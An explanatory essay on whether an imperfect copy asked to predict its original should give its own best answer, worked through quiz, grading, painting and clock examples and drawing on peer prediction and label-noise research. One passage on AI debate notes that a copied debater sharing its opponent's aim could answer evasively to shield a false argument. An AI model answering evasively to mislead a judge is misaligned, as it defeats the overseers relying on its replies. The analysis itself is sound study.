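# How an imperfect copy should answer when it is used to predict its original

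## What is the problem of the copy that must predict its original?

One way to forecast what a person will do is to build a duplicate of that person, put it in the same situation and see what it does. Philosophers who work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, have used such duplicates in thought experiments since at least the 1970s. A problem arises when the duplicate knows it has small faults. If someone asks it a question to learn what the original would answer, it has to decide whether to give its own answer or guess how the original's would differ.

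In one example, a gambler has the questions for that evening's quiz show. In the morning he scans one of the contestants and builds a working copy of her mind, but the scan introduces a few faults. The host will ask the contestant for the capital of Australia and offer her Canberra, Melbourne, Perth and Sydney. Before the show, the gambler asks the copy the same question. He tells it that it is a copy and that it has faults, but not what they are, and then bets that the contestant will give the copy's answer. The copy gets one point if its answer matches hers and none otherwise, and it cares only about that point. The contestant doesn't know about the copy or the bet, and only wants to answer correctly.

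The contestant is the *original*, the agent whose answer somebody wants to predict. The *copy* is a simulation or duplicate of the original that may differ from it in small ways. The gambler is the *predictor*, who runs the copy and uses its reply as a forecast. A *scoring rule* sets the value of each reply, in this case one point for an exact match.

Suppose the copy decides the answer is probably Canberra but might be Sydney. It can reply "Canberra". This is its *best answer*, the one an agent gives when it tries to answer the question correctly using everything it knows. Or it can try to predict what the contestant will say and reply with that. If that reply differs from its best answer, it is a *second-order answer*.

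The copy can correct for its faults only if it knows which way they run. Someone whose watch runs five minutes slow can add five minutes, but someone who knows only that the watch is unreliable can't correct the time. The second-order answer is appealing because the copy scores for saying what the contestant says, whatever it believes itself, and it has faults she doesn't have, so the two will disagree on some questions. But if the copy gives up Canberra, it has to pick one of three other cities, and knowing that it is faulty gives it no reason to prefer any of them. If its errors are random, its own answer is still the most likely match.

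### Where the set-up comes from

The idea of predicting a person with a replica entered philosophy through Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you choose between taking only an opaque box and taking both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if he predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. David Lewis suggested in 1979 that the predictor could predict the choice reliably by making a replica of the chooser, putting it in a replica of the predicament and watching what it did. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) quotes this suggestion and describes a procedure in more detail. The predictor measures the participant's brain and body in an examination room, simulates the coming deliberation faster than real time, and fills the boxes according to the result before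 the participant starts deliberating.

Copying a person to predict their choice takes a lot of resources, and statistics would be enough for many purposes. Neal thinks a predictor could get reasonably good results from facts about which groups a person belongs to. Near-perfect accuracy is harder, because a choice can depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil lead snaps during a calculation. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines a chooser who counts the letters in a few words remembered from summer camp, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. A predictor would need that memory too in order to foresee the choice.

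The same is true of the quiz, up to a point. If contestants nearly always know the capital of Australia, the gambler can bet on Canberra without a scan. The copy is useful on the questions the contestant would get wrong, because it has inherited her misconceptions along with her knowledge. A copy that tries to answer correctly can therefore still be good at predicting her mistakes.

Game theory has a formal definition of *simulation* that fits the gambler's side of the story fairly well. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) starts from an ordinary two-player game and adds an option for one player to pay a cost *c*, learn the action *b* that the other player has chosen, and make the best response to it. The simulating player's payoff is then the value of the best response to *b*, minus *c*. For the gambler, *c* is the price of the scan, and the best response to "Canberra"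 is a bet on Canberra. However, the simulating player in the formal game learns the other player's actual move, while the gambler learns only what a faulty copy replied.

For humans, that gap may never close completely. Neal points out that, according to quantum physics, nobody can duplicate the full physical state of a brain without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation is impossible in principle. Nobody knows yet whether a rougher one would be good enough, which is an empirical question. Neal guesses that a close simulation is possible in principle, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original. He calls this guess only somewhat informed. He makes an exception for programs on digital computers, whose state can be copied exactly. If a program's surroundings are also artificial, its copy will do exactly what the original does.

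The set-up is decades old. The advice that an imperfect copy should still give its own best answer rests on standard assumptions about errors and scoring rather than on the authority of a classic paper, so it is only as good as those assumptions are in a given case.

### Noise, bias and differences in what the two know

"Imperfect" covers at least three conditions, and they call for different replies.

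The copy may have *noise*, meaning random errors with no known direction. Unless stated otherwise, these errors occur independently in the copy and the original. For example, the scan may have scrambled a small, arbitrary set of connections, so that the copy gives an odd answer to one question in twenty. The original may also make random errors, because she is tired in the evening or can't recall a name she knows perfectly well. The *core answer* is the answer that the copy and the original would both give if neither made a random error. On the Australian question, the core answer might be Canberra, even though either of them could sometimes say Perth.

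*Bias* is an error with a known or knowable direction. Suppose the copy learns that the scanner reliably loses whatever a person learned in the last week, and remembers that the contestant had planned to spend that week studying capital cities, starting with the ones she always got wrong. The copy now knows something about how it is faulty. It can ask how a week of study would have changed its belief about Australia's capital, and may then have a reason to give an answer it doesn't believe. A predictor can often discover a bias even when the copy can't, for example by asking the copy a hundred questions the contestant has already answered and looking for a pattern in the errors.

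The copy and the original may also differ in information or ability, even if nothing has gone wrong. The contestant will hear the host stress one of the four names in the studio, while the copy read the question off a screen. She gets thirty seconds to answer and the copy got five. Such a difference supports a correction only if the copy can tell which way it would change her answer. The copy may know that she will hear a hint without knowing which name it favours. It may also know *more* than the original. Suppose a technician lets slip that the official answer is Canberra, when the copy would otherwise have said Sydney. Because a best answer is defined as using everything the copy knows, its best answer is now true but a worse forecast of hers.

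### A best answer is a considered answer

Much of the appeal of the second-order answer comes from confusing an agent's best answer with its first thought. Suppose the copy first thinks of "Sydney". It then recalls that it has confused largest cities with capitals before, that quiz writers like to use this trap, and that it remembers little about Australian politics, so it changes its answer to "Canberra". Its best answer already includes this ordinary caution about its own mistakes, as well as anything it knows about damage to its memory. If it then changes its answer again because it is a faulty copy, it counts the same doubt twice.

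A small calculation shows how much can depend on this. It borrows from research on peer prediction, which looks for ways to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check, usually by comparing them with somebody else's answers. The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays for every question on which two people agree. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, state when honesty pays under this scheme. Each person receives a private signal, such as an impression of an essay's quality. They call the signals *self-dominating* if a person who has received the signal σ always thinks it more likely that the other received σ than that the other received any different signal σ′:

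Pr(other has σ | I have σ) > Pr(other has σ′ | I have σ), for every σ′ other than σ.

If that condition holds and the other person is honest, a person is most likely to match the other's report by reporting their own signal. If the condition fails for some signal, a person who gets that signal is more likely to match by reporting something else. With the copy and the original as the two people, this is the closest formal analogue of the claim about imperfect copies.

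Now suppose that nine essays in ten deserve a pass, and that two graders each form a wrong impression of one essay in five, independently of each other. Out of every hundred essays, the first grader will have the impression "fail" for eight of the ten bad ones and eighteen of the ninety good ones, or 26 in total. The second grader will share that impression in only ten of those 26 cases. If he reports his raw impressions and she wants to match him, she should say "pass" even when her own impression is "fail".

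Eighteen of the 26 essays really are good, so "pass" is also what the first grader should believe once she accounts for her own error rate. The result therefore doesn't favor the second-order answer over her own best answer, which was a good guide to the other grader's report, unlike her first impression. If the second grader also accounts for his error rate, he will say "pass" whatever his impression was, and the two will always agree. They will also never fail a bad essay, which is a problem for the school but doesn't affect how often they match. With two options and errors this symmetrical, the considered answer is also the one most likely to match, but a known bias can make the two differ.

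### What the reply is for

So far the copy's only aim has been to match the original. Its reply can also serve other aims, and advice that is good for one aim may be bad for another.

The predictor may want the truth. Perhaps he has no bet on the contestant and copied her because she is good at geography and he needs to know the capital of Australia. Then the copy should, more or less by definition, give its best answer, regardless of what the contestant would have said.

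He may also want to combine the replies of many copies. If he runs a hundred copies, each with its own faults, and goes with the most common reply, each reply matters for its effect on the total, and the best single forecast may not be the most useful vote. Neal considers a predictor who runs several simulations because each one is somewhat unreliable, and finds that the participant in Newcomb's problem may then do best to choose at random, which would be strange in the quiz.

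The copy may also care about how the predictor will use its reply. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated participant's choice decides whether the million goes into the box, and Neal assumes that the simulation wants the real participant to have it. Such a copy picks its reply for its effect on the original's fortunes and values accuracy only as a means to that end. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates before a judge in which one debater may question a copy of the opponent, taken from an earlier point in the debate, and quote the reply as evidence. If the opponent is defending a false claim with a deliberately vague argument, a straight reply from the copy can defeat that argument. A copy that shares the opponent's aim therefore has good reason to protect the opponent by being evasive.

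Even when the copy's only aim is to match the original, its best reply depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the contestant has to name the year the Eiffel Tower opened. After allowing for slips on both sides, the copy thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will say 1889, a 30 per cent chance that she will say 1900 and a 30 per cent chance that she will say 1901. If only an exact match earns the point, the copy should reply 1889. If it loses a fixed amount for each year of error, it should reply 1900, the median of her possible answers. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best whole-year reply is 1896, which is close to their average, even though the copy is sure she won't say it. The copy has the same beliefs about the original in all three cases, so there is no right reply until both the scoring rule and the kind of imperfection the copy has are specified.

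The quiz case depends heavily on two further assumptions. One is that the contestant isn't trying to match anybody. If she hears about the bet and wants the gambler to win it, she has to think about the copy's reply while the copy thinks about hers. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) describes this problem for two players, Amanda and Ben, whose payment depends on agreeing. Besides her own truthful response, Amanda must consider what Ben might truthfully say and how best to reply to that, and Ben should reason the same way about her. Truthful answers are not always an equilibrium of such a game, because a player may gain by departing from the truth even when the other sticks to it. Players in this position may look for a *focal point*, an option that people pick in order to match each other because it stands out. Sydney might be one, as the most famous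 of the four cities. The contestant in the quiz doesn't reason about the copy, so the copy's reasoning about her can stop after one step.

The other assumption is that the copy knows it is the copy. Aaronson and Neal both argue that a good enough simulation could not tell that it was one. The chooser would then have *self-locating uncertainty*, not knowing which of several similar agents one is. A contestant in that state can't choose one reply for the copy and another for herself. She can choose a *policy*, a rule that fixes an agent's answer for every situation it might be in. Whatever she decides in the studio will also be her reply if she is in the gambler's machine.

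## Why does a copy with random errors do best by giving its own answer?

Under fairly simple assumptions, one can prove in a few lines of algebra that the copy does best by giving its own answer. The proof applies to the simplest version of the quiz, in which the contestant only wants to be right, the copy knows that it is the copy, and the copy scores one point if its answer matches hers exactly.

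Suppose a question has K possible answers, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the core answer. The copy and the contestant each give the core answer with probability p. When either of them slips, the error is equally likely to land on any of the other K − 1 answers, so each particular wrong answer has probability

r = (1 − p)/(K − 1).

The two make errors independently. An error here is any answer that differs from the core answer, even if the core answer is false. If the contestant has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, Sydney is the core answer, and a copy that says Canberra has made an error.

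Crowdsourcing researchers use the same model for people who label items. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls it the "homogenous Dawid-Skene model". In this model, a worker labels every item correctly with the same fixed probability, and when the worker makes a mistake, each of the other labels is equally likely.

### The calculation

The copy arrives at an answer, x. Either x is the core answer and the copy didn't slip, or the core answer is something else and the copy slipped onto x. Because all the answers started out equally likely, the copy should assign probability p to x being the core answer and probability r to each of the others.

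The contestant can end up saying x in two ways. The core answer may be x and she gives it, which has probability p × p. Or the core answer may be one of the K − 1 others and she slips onto x, just as the copy did, which has probability r × r for each of them. So

Pr(she says x) = p² + (K − 1)r².

She can end up saying some particular other answer, y, in three ways. The core answer may be x and she slips onto y (pr). It may be y, in which case only the copy slipped (rp). Or it may be one of the K − 2 answers that are neither x nor y, and the two of them slipped in different directions (r² for each). So

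Pr(she says y) = 2pr + (K − 2)r².

Subtracting one from the other leaves p² − 2pr + r², which is (p − r)². A square is never negative, so the copy can never gain by switching from x to y. The difference is zero only when p = r, in which case the original and the copy are both guessing at random and every reply is equally good.

With four cities and p = 0.8, r is about 0.067. A copy that arrives at Canberra has a 65.3 per cent chance of matching the contestant if it answers Canberra. This is the sum of a 64 per cent chance that neither slipped and a 1.3 per cent chance that both slipped to Canberra. Melbourne, Perth and Sydney each have an 11.6 per cent chance of matching, so switching to any of them would cut the copy's chance of a point by more than four-fifths.

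The square can also be derived by treating each player as someone who sometimes picks a city at random. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes symmetric noise as a process that, with some probability, ignores the true label and draws one uniformly from the whole list. For the quiz, this means that each player has a 26.7 per cent chance of picking at random from the four cities. A quarter of those picks land on the core answer, which leaves the 20 per cent error rate. The chance that a given player didn't pick at random is 73.3 per cent, which is p − r. The chance that neither did is the square of that, 53.8 per cent, and in that case their answers always match. If at least one of them picked at random, the copy's answer gives no information about the contestant's, and all four cities are equally likely. The copy's own answer is therefore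 right whenever neither player picked at random and in a quarter of the remaining cases, while any other city is right only in a quarter of the remaining cases.

Giving both players the same p is a bit artificial, because the copy is supposed to be the damaged one. If the contestant instead gives the core answer with probability q, and each wrong answer with probability s = (1 − q)/(K − 1), the difference becomes (p − r)(q − s). This is positive whenever both players give the core answer more often than blind guessing would. For example, if K = 4 and the copy gives the core answer 60 per cent of the time and the contestant 90 per cent, the copy has a 55.3 per cent chance of matching her with its own answer and 14.9 per cent with each alternative.

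### More noise makes the forecast worse but leaves the reply alone

Here are the chances for a question with four answers, when both players have the same error rate:

| Chance that each gives the core answer | Chance that she says the copy's answer | Chance that she says a given other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.3% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 11.6% |
| 65% | 46.3% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
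| 35% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The accuracy of the forecast falls quickly, because an error by either player can spoil a match. But the figures in the middle column stay higher than those in the right-hand column until both players are guessing at random. A gambler who learns that his scanner is worse than he thought should therefore bet less money, but the copy has no reason to answer differently.

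The same curve appears in machine learning research on classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how often an ideal classifier will agree with labels that contain uniform noise. The formula is quadratic in the noise level, and when the true label is never in doubt it reduces to p² + (K − 1)r². Its minimum is 1/K, reached when the share of wrong labels is (K − 1)/K. The last row of the table shows this minimum for four answers.

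The row for 50 per cent is the odd one, because the copy knows that its own answer will probably not match the contestant's. Two times out of three, she will name a different city. But the copy has to guess a particular city, and each of the other three has only a two-ninths chance of being hers, compared with a third for the copy's own answer.

### An error of unknown direction gives nothing to correct

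The argument also works without the algebra. The JCGM, an international committee that publishes guides to measurement, defines a correction as "compensation for an estimated systematic effect". Like the owner of the unreliable watch, a copy that knows only that it is noisy has no such estimate, so it has no basis for correcting its answer.

In the quiz, the copy has no evidence favoring any one of Melbourne, Perth and Sydney over the other two, so it should treat them as equally likely. Canberra is then the best guess unless its probability is below one in four. Nothing in the set-up could make it that low, because the copy's own answer of Canberra is some evidence that the contestant will give the same answer. That evidence is weak if the copy is badly damaged, but even then it doesn't make Perth more likely than Canberra.

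The self-dominating condition from the essay-grading example generalizes this argument, and the copy's answer meets that condition by a margin of (p − r)². *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) proves in one step that honest reporting earns the highest expected payment under this condition, because when the peer is honest, the expected payment for a report is the probability that the peer observed the same thing.

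Faltings and colleagues think the condition is reasonable when people observe the same thing, such as the number of customers in a restaurant at a given moment. They think it is too strong for product reviews, because a buyer who gets a bad sample of a popular product may still expect most other buyers to be happy. A copy and its original are much more like the people counting customers, because they face the same question with nearly the same mind.

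### The copy knows it is wrong somewhere

One might object that, over a long quiz, the copy can be almost certain that some of its answers differ from the contestant's, so it seems stubborn to hand them all in unchanged.

The copy should expect to miss some questions, but it doesn't know which ones. Suppose there are twenty questions with four options each, and p = 0.8. The copy should expect about thirteen matches and seven misses, and its chance of matching on all twenty is about one in 5,000. If it changes seven randomly chosen answers to other options, its expected number of matches falls from 13.1 to 9.3, because most of the answers it changes would have been matches, and most of the misses it changes are still misses. Similarly, an author can believe every sentence in her book and still have good reason to apologize in the preface for likely errors, without knowing which sentence to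 delete.

The copy should still give its own answers when it is rewarded only for reaching a certain score, even if that score is higher than it expects to get. Suppose it expects to match the original on thirteen questions but gets nothing unless it matches on at least fifteen. A gambler might switch some answers in the hope of a higher total. But each question is worth either a point or nothing, and the copy's own answer always has the best chance of earning the point, so switching lowers the average without making a high score more likely. Zhang and colleagues show that when signals are self-dominating, honest reports give the best chance of reaching *any* given score, so they suit everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

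Evidence about a particular question would help. If the copy noticed that it had no memories of Australia, its confidence in Canberra should drop. Even then, Canberra stays the best reply until some other city becomes more likely to be the core answer. If the remaining doubt is spread evenly over three other cities, that happens only when the copy's confidence in Canberra falls below 25 per cent.

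### Should the copy answer at random?

Another suggestion is that the copy should express its uncertainty by randomizing its answer. If it thinks there is a 65.3 per cent chance that the contestant will say Canberra and an 11.6 per cent chance for each other city, it could choose a city at random with those probabilities. Psychologists call this *probability matching*, while always choosing the most likely option is called *maximizing*. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* describes both as policies for turning probabilities into a choice.

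Under exact-match scoring, the dice are expensive. The copy matches if the dice and the contestant both come up with the same city, and the chance of that is

0.653² + 3 × 0.116² ≈ 0.467.

So the copy would match the original 46.7 per cent of the time instead of 65.3, and lose more than a quarter of its points. If it picked at random according to its beliefs about the core answer, with 80 per cent on Canberra and 6.7 on each of the others, it would still match only 54.6 per cent of the time.

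Choosing at random with different weights can't beat always giving the most likely reply. Whatever weights the copy uses, its chance of a match is a weighted average of the chances for the four replies, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. Random choice does equally well only if the copy always picks the most likely reply, or picks only among replies tied for most likely.

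People sometimes make this mistake when money is at stake. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the standard example of two buttons, one of which pays off on 70 per cent of trials and the other on 30. Always pressing the better button wins 70 per cent of the time, while splitting presses 70 to 30 wins only 58 per cent (0.7² + 0.3²). Koehler and James point out that each press of the worse button gives up a higher chance of a prize for a lower chance of the same prize, which is hard to defend on any ordinary view of rational choice.

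In the quiz, the copy makes one reply and the contestant gives one answer. The copy already misses some matches through accidental slips, and rolling dice would add deliberate slips to these. I suspect the dice appeal to people because they would make the copy a more lifelike simulation, since the contestant's own answers would vary if she could take the quiz many times. That variation might be useful to a predictor who runs many copies to see the spread of her possible answers.

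### What the proof assumes

The contestant isn't trying to match the copy. If she were, p and r would no longer describe her answers. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that people paid for agreement can collect the maximum payment by all submitting the same report, regardless of what they observed. If the contestant had agreed to always name the first city on the list, a copy that knew this should name it too, whatever it believed about Australia.

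Only an exact match earns credit, and every match earns the same amount. A different reply can be best when a numerical answer earns credit for a near miss, as with the year of the Eiffel Tower, or when some matches earn more than others. If a match on Perth earned six points and a match on Canberra earned one, Perth's 11.6 per cent chance of matching would give a slightly higher expected score than Canberra's 65.3 per cent. Faltings and colleagues designed their Peer Truth Serum to pay more for agreement on answers that are rare among earlier reports, so that people have less reason to hide an unusual observation.

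The proof also gives every answer the same prior chance of being the core answer, but this matters less than it seems to. With p = 0.8 and four cities, a copy that arrives at Canberra has twelve-to-one evidence for Canberra over Sydney (p divided by r). It should prefer Sydney only if Sydney was more than twelve times as likely to begin with. In that case, a careful copy would take this into account, and its considered answer would be Sydney.

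The copy does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely after taking everything into account. Let π be the probability it then assigns to a given city being the core answer. The contestant will name that city with probability πp + (1 − π)r, or r + (p − r)π. As long as p is larger than r, this rises with π, so the most likely core answer is also her most likely reply, however uneven the prior chances are. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove the equivalent result for classifiers: symmetric noise keeps the K possible labels in the same order of probability as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same threshold for its own training method.

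Priebe and colleagues also trained image classifiers on two standard sets of pictures with ten categories each. Performance fell very slowly until close to 90 per cent of the labels were wrong, which is the limit for ten categories. This is good evidence that the ordering holds in practice when the errors are symmetric. We can learn little from it about whether a real copy's errors would be symmetric, because the researchers generated the noise themselves.

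The result depends mostly on the errors being symmetric, meaning that each wrong answer is equally likely. It depends less on the two players' errors being independent, since a tendency to make the *same* error would only make the copy's own answer a better forecast. But if nearly all the contestant's errors name one particular city, the copy may need to correct for that. Oyen and colleagues find that when every error on a label goes to a single wrong label, the ranking of labels by probability can change at 50 per cent noise, however many labels there are. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that, within a fixed list of answers, only symmetric errors preserve the ranking in every case. With asymmetric errors, the copy's own answer may still be the best forecast on a given question, but the copy can't rely on that without knowing how asymmetric the errors are.

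## When does knowing about the copy's errors justify a different answer?

A copy may know more about its errors than how often it makes them. It may know which answers the contestant usually gives, how cautious she is, what she will see in the studio, or in which direction its own replies tend to err. With this knowledge, the copy can sometimes predict her answer better by giving a reply it doesn't believe. This happens less often than one might expect, mainly because a careful copy has already used most of what it knows to reach its best answer.

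### Base rates

Suppose the host shows a painting and asks whether it is genuine or a forgery. The contestant answers "genuine" to 90 per cent of such questions. The copy's first impression disagrees with her answer 20 per cent of the time, whichever answer she gives. This time, the copy's first impression is that the painting is a forgery.

When the first essay grader's impression was "fail", it was right only eight times in 26, or 31 per cent of the time. When the copy's impression is "forgery", it will match the contestant's answer just as rarely, so the copy should reply "genuine".

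The same result can be worked out with odds. Before the copy looks, the odds are nine to one that the contestant will say "genuine". The copy is four times as likely to have an impression of forgery when she is going to say "forgery" as when she is going to say "genuine" (80 per cent against 20), so that impression is four-to-one evidence for "forgery". That leaves odds of nine to four in favor of "genuine". On the Australian question the copy's evidence was twelve to one, because its errors were spread across three wrong cities. With only two options, every error produces the same wrong answer, so the evidence is weaker and an ordinary base rate can outweigh it.

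Psychologists know this calculation from the cab problem. *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016), a textbook chapter, works through a version in which a cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night. Blue cabs cause 15 per cent of the city's night-time accidents and Green cabs cause the rest. A witness who identifies either color correctly 80 per cent of the time says the cab was Blue. The probability that it was Blue is 41 per cent, but most people answer 80, as Kong, Wang and Wang note in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024).

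The textbook chapter mentions a complication that matters greatly for copies. The witness may have already known that Blue cabs were rare and allowed for it before speaking. Such a witness would say "Blue" only after an unusually good look at the cab. Discounting the testimony because Blue cabs are rare would then count the same fact twice.

The figure of 31 per cent likewise applies to a raw impression. If the copy knows that about 90 per cent of the paintings in the round are genuine, its best answer is already "genuine", just as the grader's considered answer was "pass". If it still thinks "forgery" after allowing for the base rate, it must have had evidence stronger than nine to one. For example, the copy might treat a misspelled signature as twenty-to-one evidence that she will say "forgery". With the base rate included, the odds are 20 to 9 for "forgery", a probability of 69 per cent.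 If the copy applies the base rate a second time, the odds become 20 to 81, and it switches to "genuine", the less likely answer.

The forecast should use the base rate at which the contestant *says* "genuine", not the rate at which paintings are genuine. The two will be close if she is competent. But suppose half the paintings are forgeries and she says "genuine" nine times in ten because she hates to accuse anyone of fraud. If the scan lost this scruple, the copy will think "forgery" far more often than she says it, and so has a good reason to answer "genuine" in some cases where it believes the painting is a forgery.

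### Copies that use the base rate halfway

A copy of a human may well use the base rate but give it too little weight. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) suggests that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant dominate. For example, a strange brushstroke seems more relevant to a particular painting than a statistic about paintings in general.

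The data in the textbook chapter are more encouraging. When the same people judged cab accidents with several different base rates, their answers clearly rose and fell with the base rate, though they may still have given it too little weight. When 85 per cent of the cabs were Blue and a good witness said "Green", the probability that the cab was Blue was 58 per cent, but the average judgment was 48. When 15 per cent were Blue and a good witness said "Blue", the probability was 41 per cent and the average judgment was 53.

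Kong and colleagues model such people with a number λ between 0, for someone who ignores the base rate, and 1, for someone who uses it fully. In their model, the person raises the base-rate odds to the power λ before combining them with the evidence. A copy with λ = ½ treats the nine-to-one odds in the painting round as three to one. Given four-to-one evidence of forgery, it wrongly answers "forgery", with 57 per cent confidence. Multiplying its odds for "genuine" by three would correct them to nine to four. A predictor who assumed that the copy had ignored the base rate would multiply by nine instead and get 27 to 4, or 87 per cent for "genuine" rather than the correct 69. In this example, the copy gives the right reply without help once λ is above about 0.63.

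The size of the correction depends on how the copy reached its answer, and the copy may not know that. People usually can't report how much weight they gave a statistic. This is one reason to leave the correction to someone who has a record of the copy's past replies.

### Numerical answers

A copy can adjust a numerical answer slightly, but if it gives up Canberra, it has to name a different city. Suppose the host shows a clock and asks how many minutes fast it is, with a negative number for a slow clock. The show's clocks are right on average, and their errors have a variance of 4, so a typical clock is about two minutes off. The copy and the contestant each measure the clock with independent noise that has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The clock errors and the noise follow bell curves. The contestant wants to minimize the squared error of her answer, and the copy wants to minimize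 the squared difference between its answer and hers.

The copy's measurement is 10. Because small errors are more common than large ones, a measurement this high probably owes something to noise, and the copy should scale it down by some factor *w*. The average squared error of its estimate of the truth is then

4(1 − *w*)² + *w*².

Here 4(1 − *w*)² is the penalty for scaling down the clock's true error along with the noise, and *w*² is the penalty for the noise that remains. The total is smallest when 8(1 − *w*) = 2*w*, which gives *w* = 0.8, so the copy's best answer is 8. If the clock's error and the noise both follow bell curves, no more complicated rule does better.

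The contestant will also multiply her own measurement by 0.8. If the copy multiplies its measurement by *v*, the average squared difference between its reply and her answer is

4(0.8 − *v*)² + 0.64 + *v*².

The 0.64 comes from the noise in her measurement, which the copy cannot change. The total is smallest when 8(0.8 − *v*) = 2*v*, which gives *v* = 0.64, so the copy should reply 6.4.

The copy thinks the clock is about 8 minutes fast, so it expects her measurement to be around 8. It also knows that she will take a fifth off whatever she measures. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, derive the same result for investors who have to guess what other investors think an asset is worth. An investor's own information has a certain weight in their estimate of the asset's value, and the square of that weight in their estimate of the average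 opinion. Squaring 0.8 gives the copy's 0.64.

The correction here is toward zero, even though the errors have no known direction, because the contestant is cautious and will pull her measurement toward zero. The copy can predict that without knowing anything about the noise in her measurement on the night. If she reported her raw measurement, the copy's best prediction would be 8 again.

The correction brings a modest gain, lowering the average squared difference by 10 per cent, from 1.28 when the copy always gives its best answer to 1.152. The example exaggerates the correction's importance because it uses a measurement of 10, and only about one measurement in 130,000 would be that far from zero. For a more typical measurement of 2.2, the best answer is about 1.8 and the best prediction about 1.4.

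The correction matters more if the contestant's measurement is much noisier than the copy's, and it disappears if she knows the truth exactly. In that case her answer *is* the truth, and the copy's best estimate of the truth is 8. The table keeps the copy's noise at 1 and varies hers:

| Variance of the contestant's noise | Best prediction when the copy measures 10 | Average squared difference with the best answer | Average squared difference with the best prediction |
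|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

A typical imperfect copy is the damaged one of the pair, so the upper rows are probably more relevant than the bottom one.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. But a copy has its original's habits of squinting and rounding, so it may repeat some of her errors, and the more of them it shares, the less it should correct for them. Suppose the copy measures 10 minutes and attributes 2 of them to noise. If half of that noise recurs in the contestant's measurement, the copy should expect her to measure 9 and answer 7.2. If all of it recurs, she will also measure 10 and answer 8.

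### Knowledge that only one of them has

When numerical answers are scored by squared error, a copy usually shouldn't adjust its answer just because the contestant will learn something new. Suppose she will see the copy's measurement of 10 as well as her own. Her answer will almost certainly not be 8, but 8 is still the best prediction, because the copy can't tell whether her extra measurement will move her up or down.

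This is an instance of the law of iterated expectations. Allen and colleagues state it for a single investor, who expects his belief tomorrow to be, on average, the same as his belief today. The law also holds for a copy and an original if the original will know everything the copy knows. It fails between people who each know something the other doesn't. The copy had to lower its answer from 8 to 6.4 because it had a measurement that the contestant would never see.

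The more common reason for a correction is that the *copy* knows something the original doesn't. Allen and colleagues consider an investor with one public and one private piece of information, equally useful for judging an asset. He should weight them equally when judging the asset, but give the public one more weight when guessing average opinion, because the other investors have seen it too. In their model, the public information would then get three-quarters of the weight and the private information one-quarter. In the extreme case, where a technician has told the copy the official answer, the copy should ignore that information when predicting the contestant, which people find hard to do.

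A multiple-choice question can require a correction even when the contestant knows strictly more than the copy. Suppose the copy sees a photograph of the front of a painting and thinks it is 60 per cent likely to be genuine. The contestant will start from the same opinion but also see the back. The copy knows that three-quarters of genuine paintings have a gallery stamp on the back and that forgeries never do.

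Out of a hundred such paintings, 60 are genuine, and 45 of those have the stamp. She will say "genuine" about the 45 with a stamp and "forgery" about the other 55, which include 15 genuine paintings and 40 forgeries. Since she will say "forgery" more often than not, the copy should reply "forgery" even though it thinks the painting is probably genuine.

The law of iterated expectations still holds in this example. The copy expects her confidence in "genuine" to average 60 per cent, because it will be 100 per cent in 45 cases and about 27 per cent in the other 55. But her answer depends only on whether that confidence ends up above or below 50 per cent. The copy can use this only if it knows what kind of clue she will get and how often it appears, not just that she will look at the back of the painting.

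### When the copy can't do what the original does

Differences in ability are harder to correct for, because the right answer may be one that the copy can't give. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, discusses a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time and takes about three seconds. The rest of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

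The robot can't stack in three seconds, which is what the person is most likely to do. A ten-second success never matches anything the person does, but a failure matches 5 per cent of the time. The robot therefore imitates the person most faithfully by failing every time, even though the person nearly always succeeds. Christiano notes that failing every time also makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the person and minimizes the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two patterns of behavior.

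Christiano uses the case to criticize a proposal for safe AI in which a machine predicts what its user would do and then does it. The proposal is appealing because the machine would never do anything its user wouldn't. But in the block-stacking case, everybody wants the robot to succeed slowly, which the user never does. Christiano thinks the sensible response is to go back to maximization, for example by rewarding the robot for how well its actions achieve what the person was trying to do. This is roughly the advice to give a best answer.

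Much of the predictor's trouble comes from a scoring rule that counts slow and fast successes as different answers. If he only wants to know whether the person will stack the blocks, a slow success predicts the result correctly 95 per cent of the time and a failure only 5 per cent. If he knows that the robot takes ten seconds to do what the person does in three, he can also correct for the speed and read "stacked in ten seconds" as a forecast of "stacked in three". But he can't learn anything useful from a robot that always fails, because it would also fail when imitating someone who succeeds half the time.

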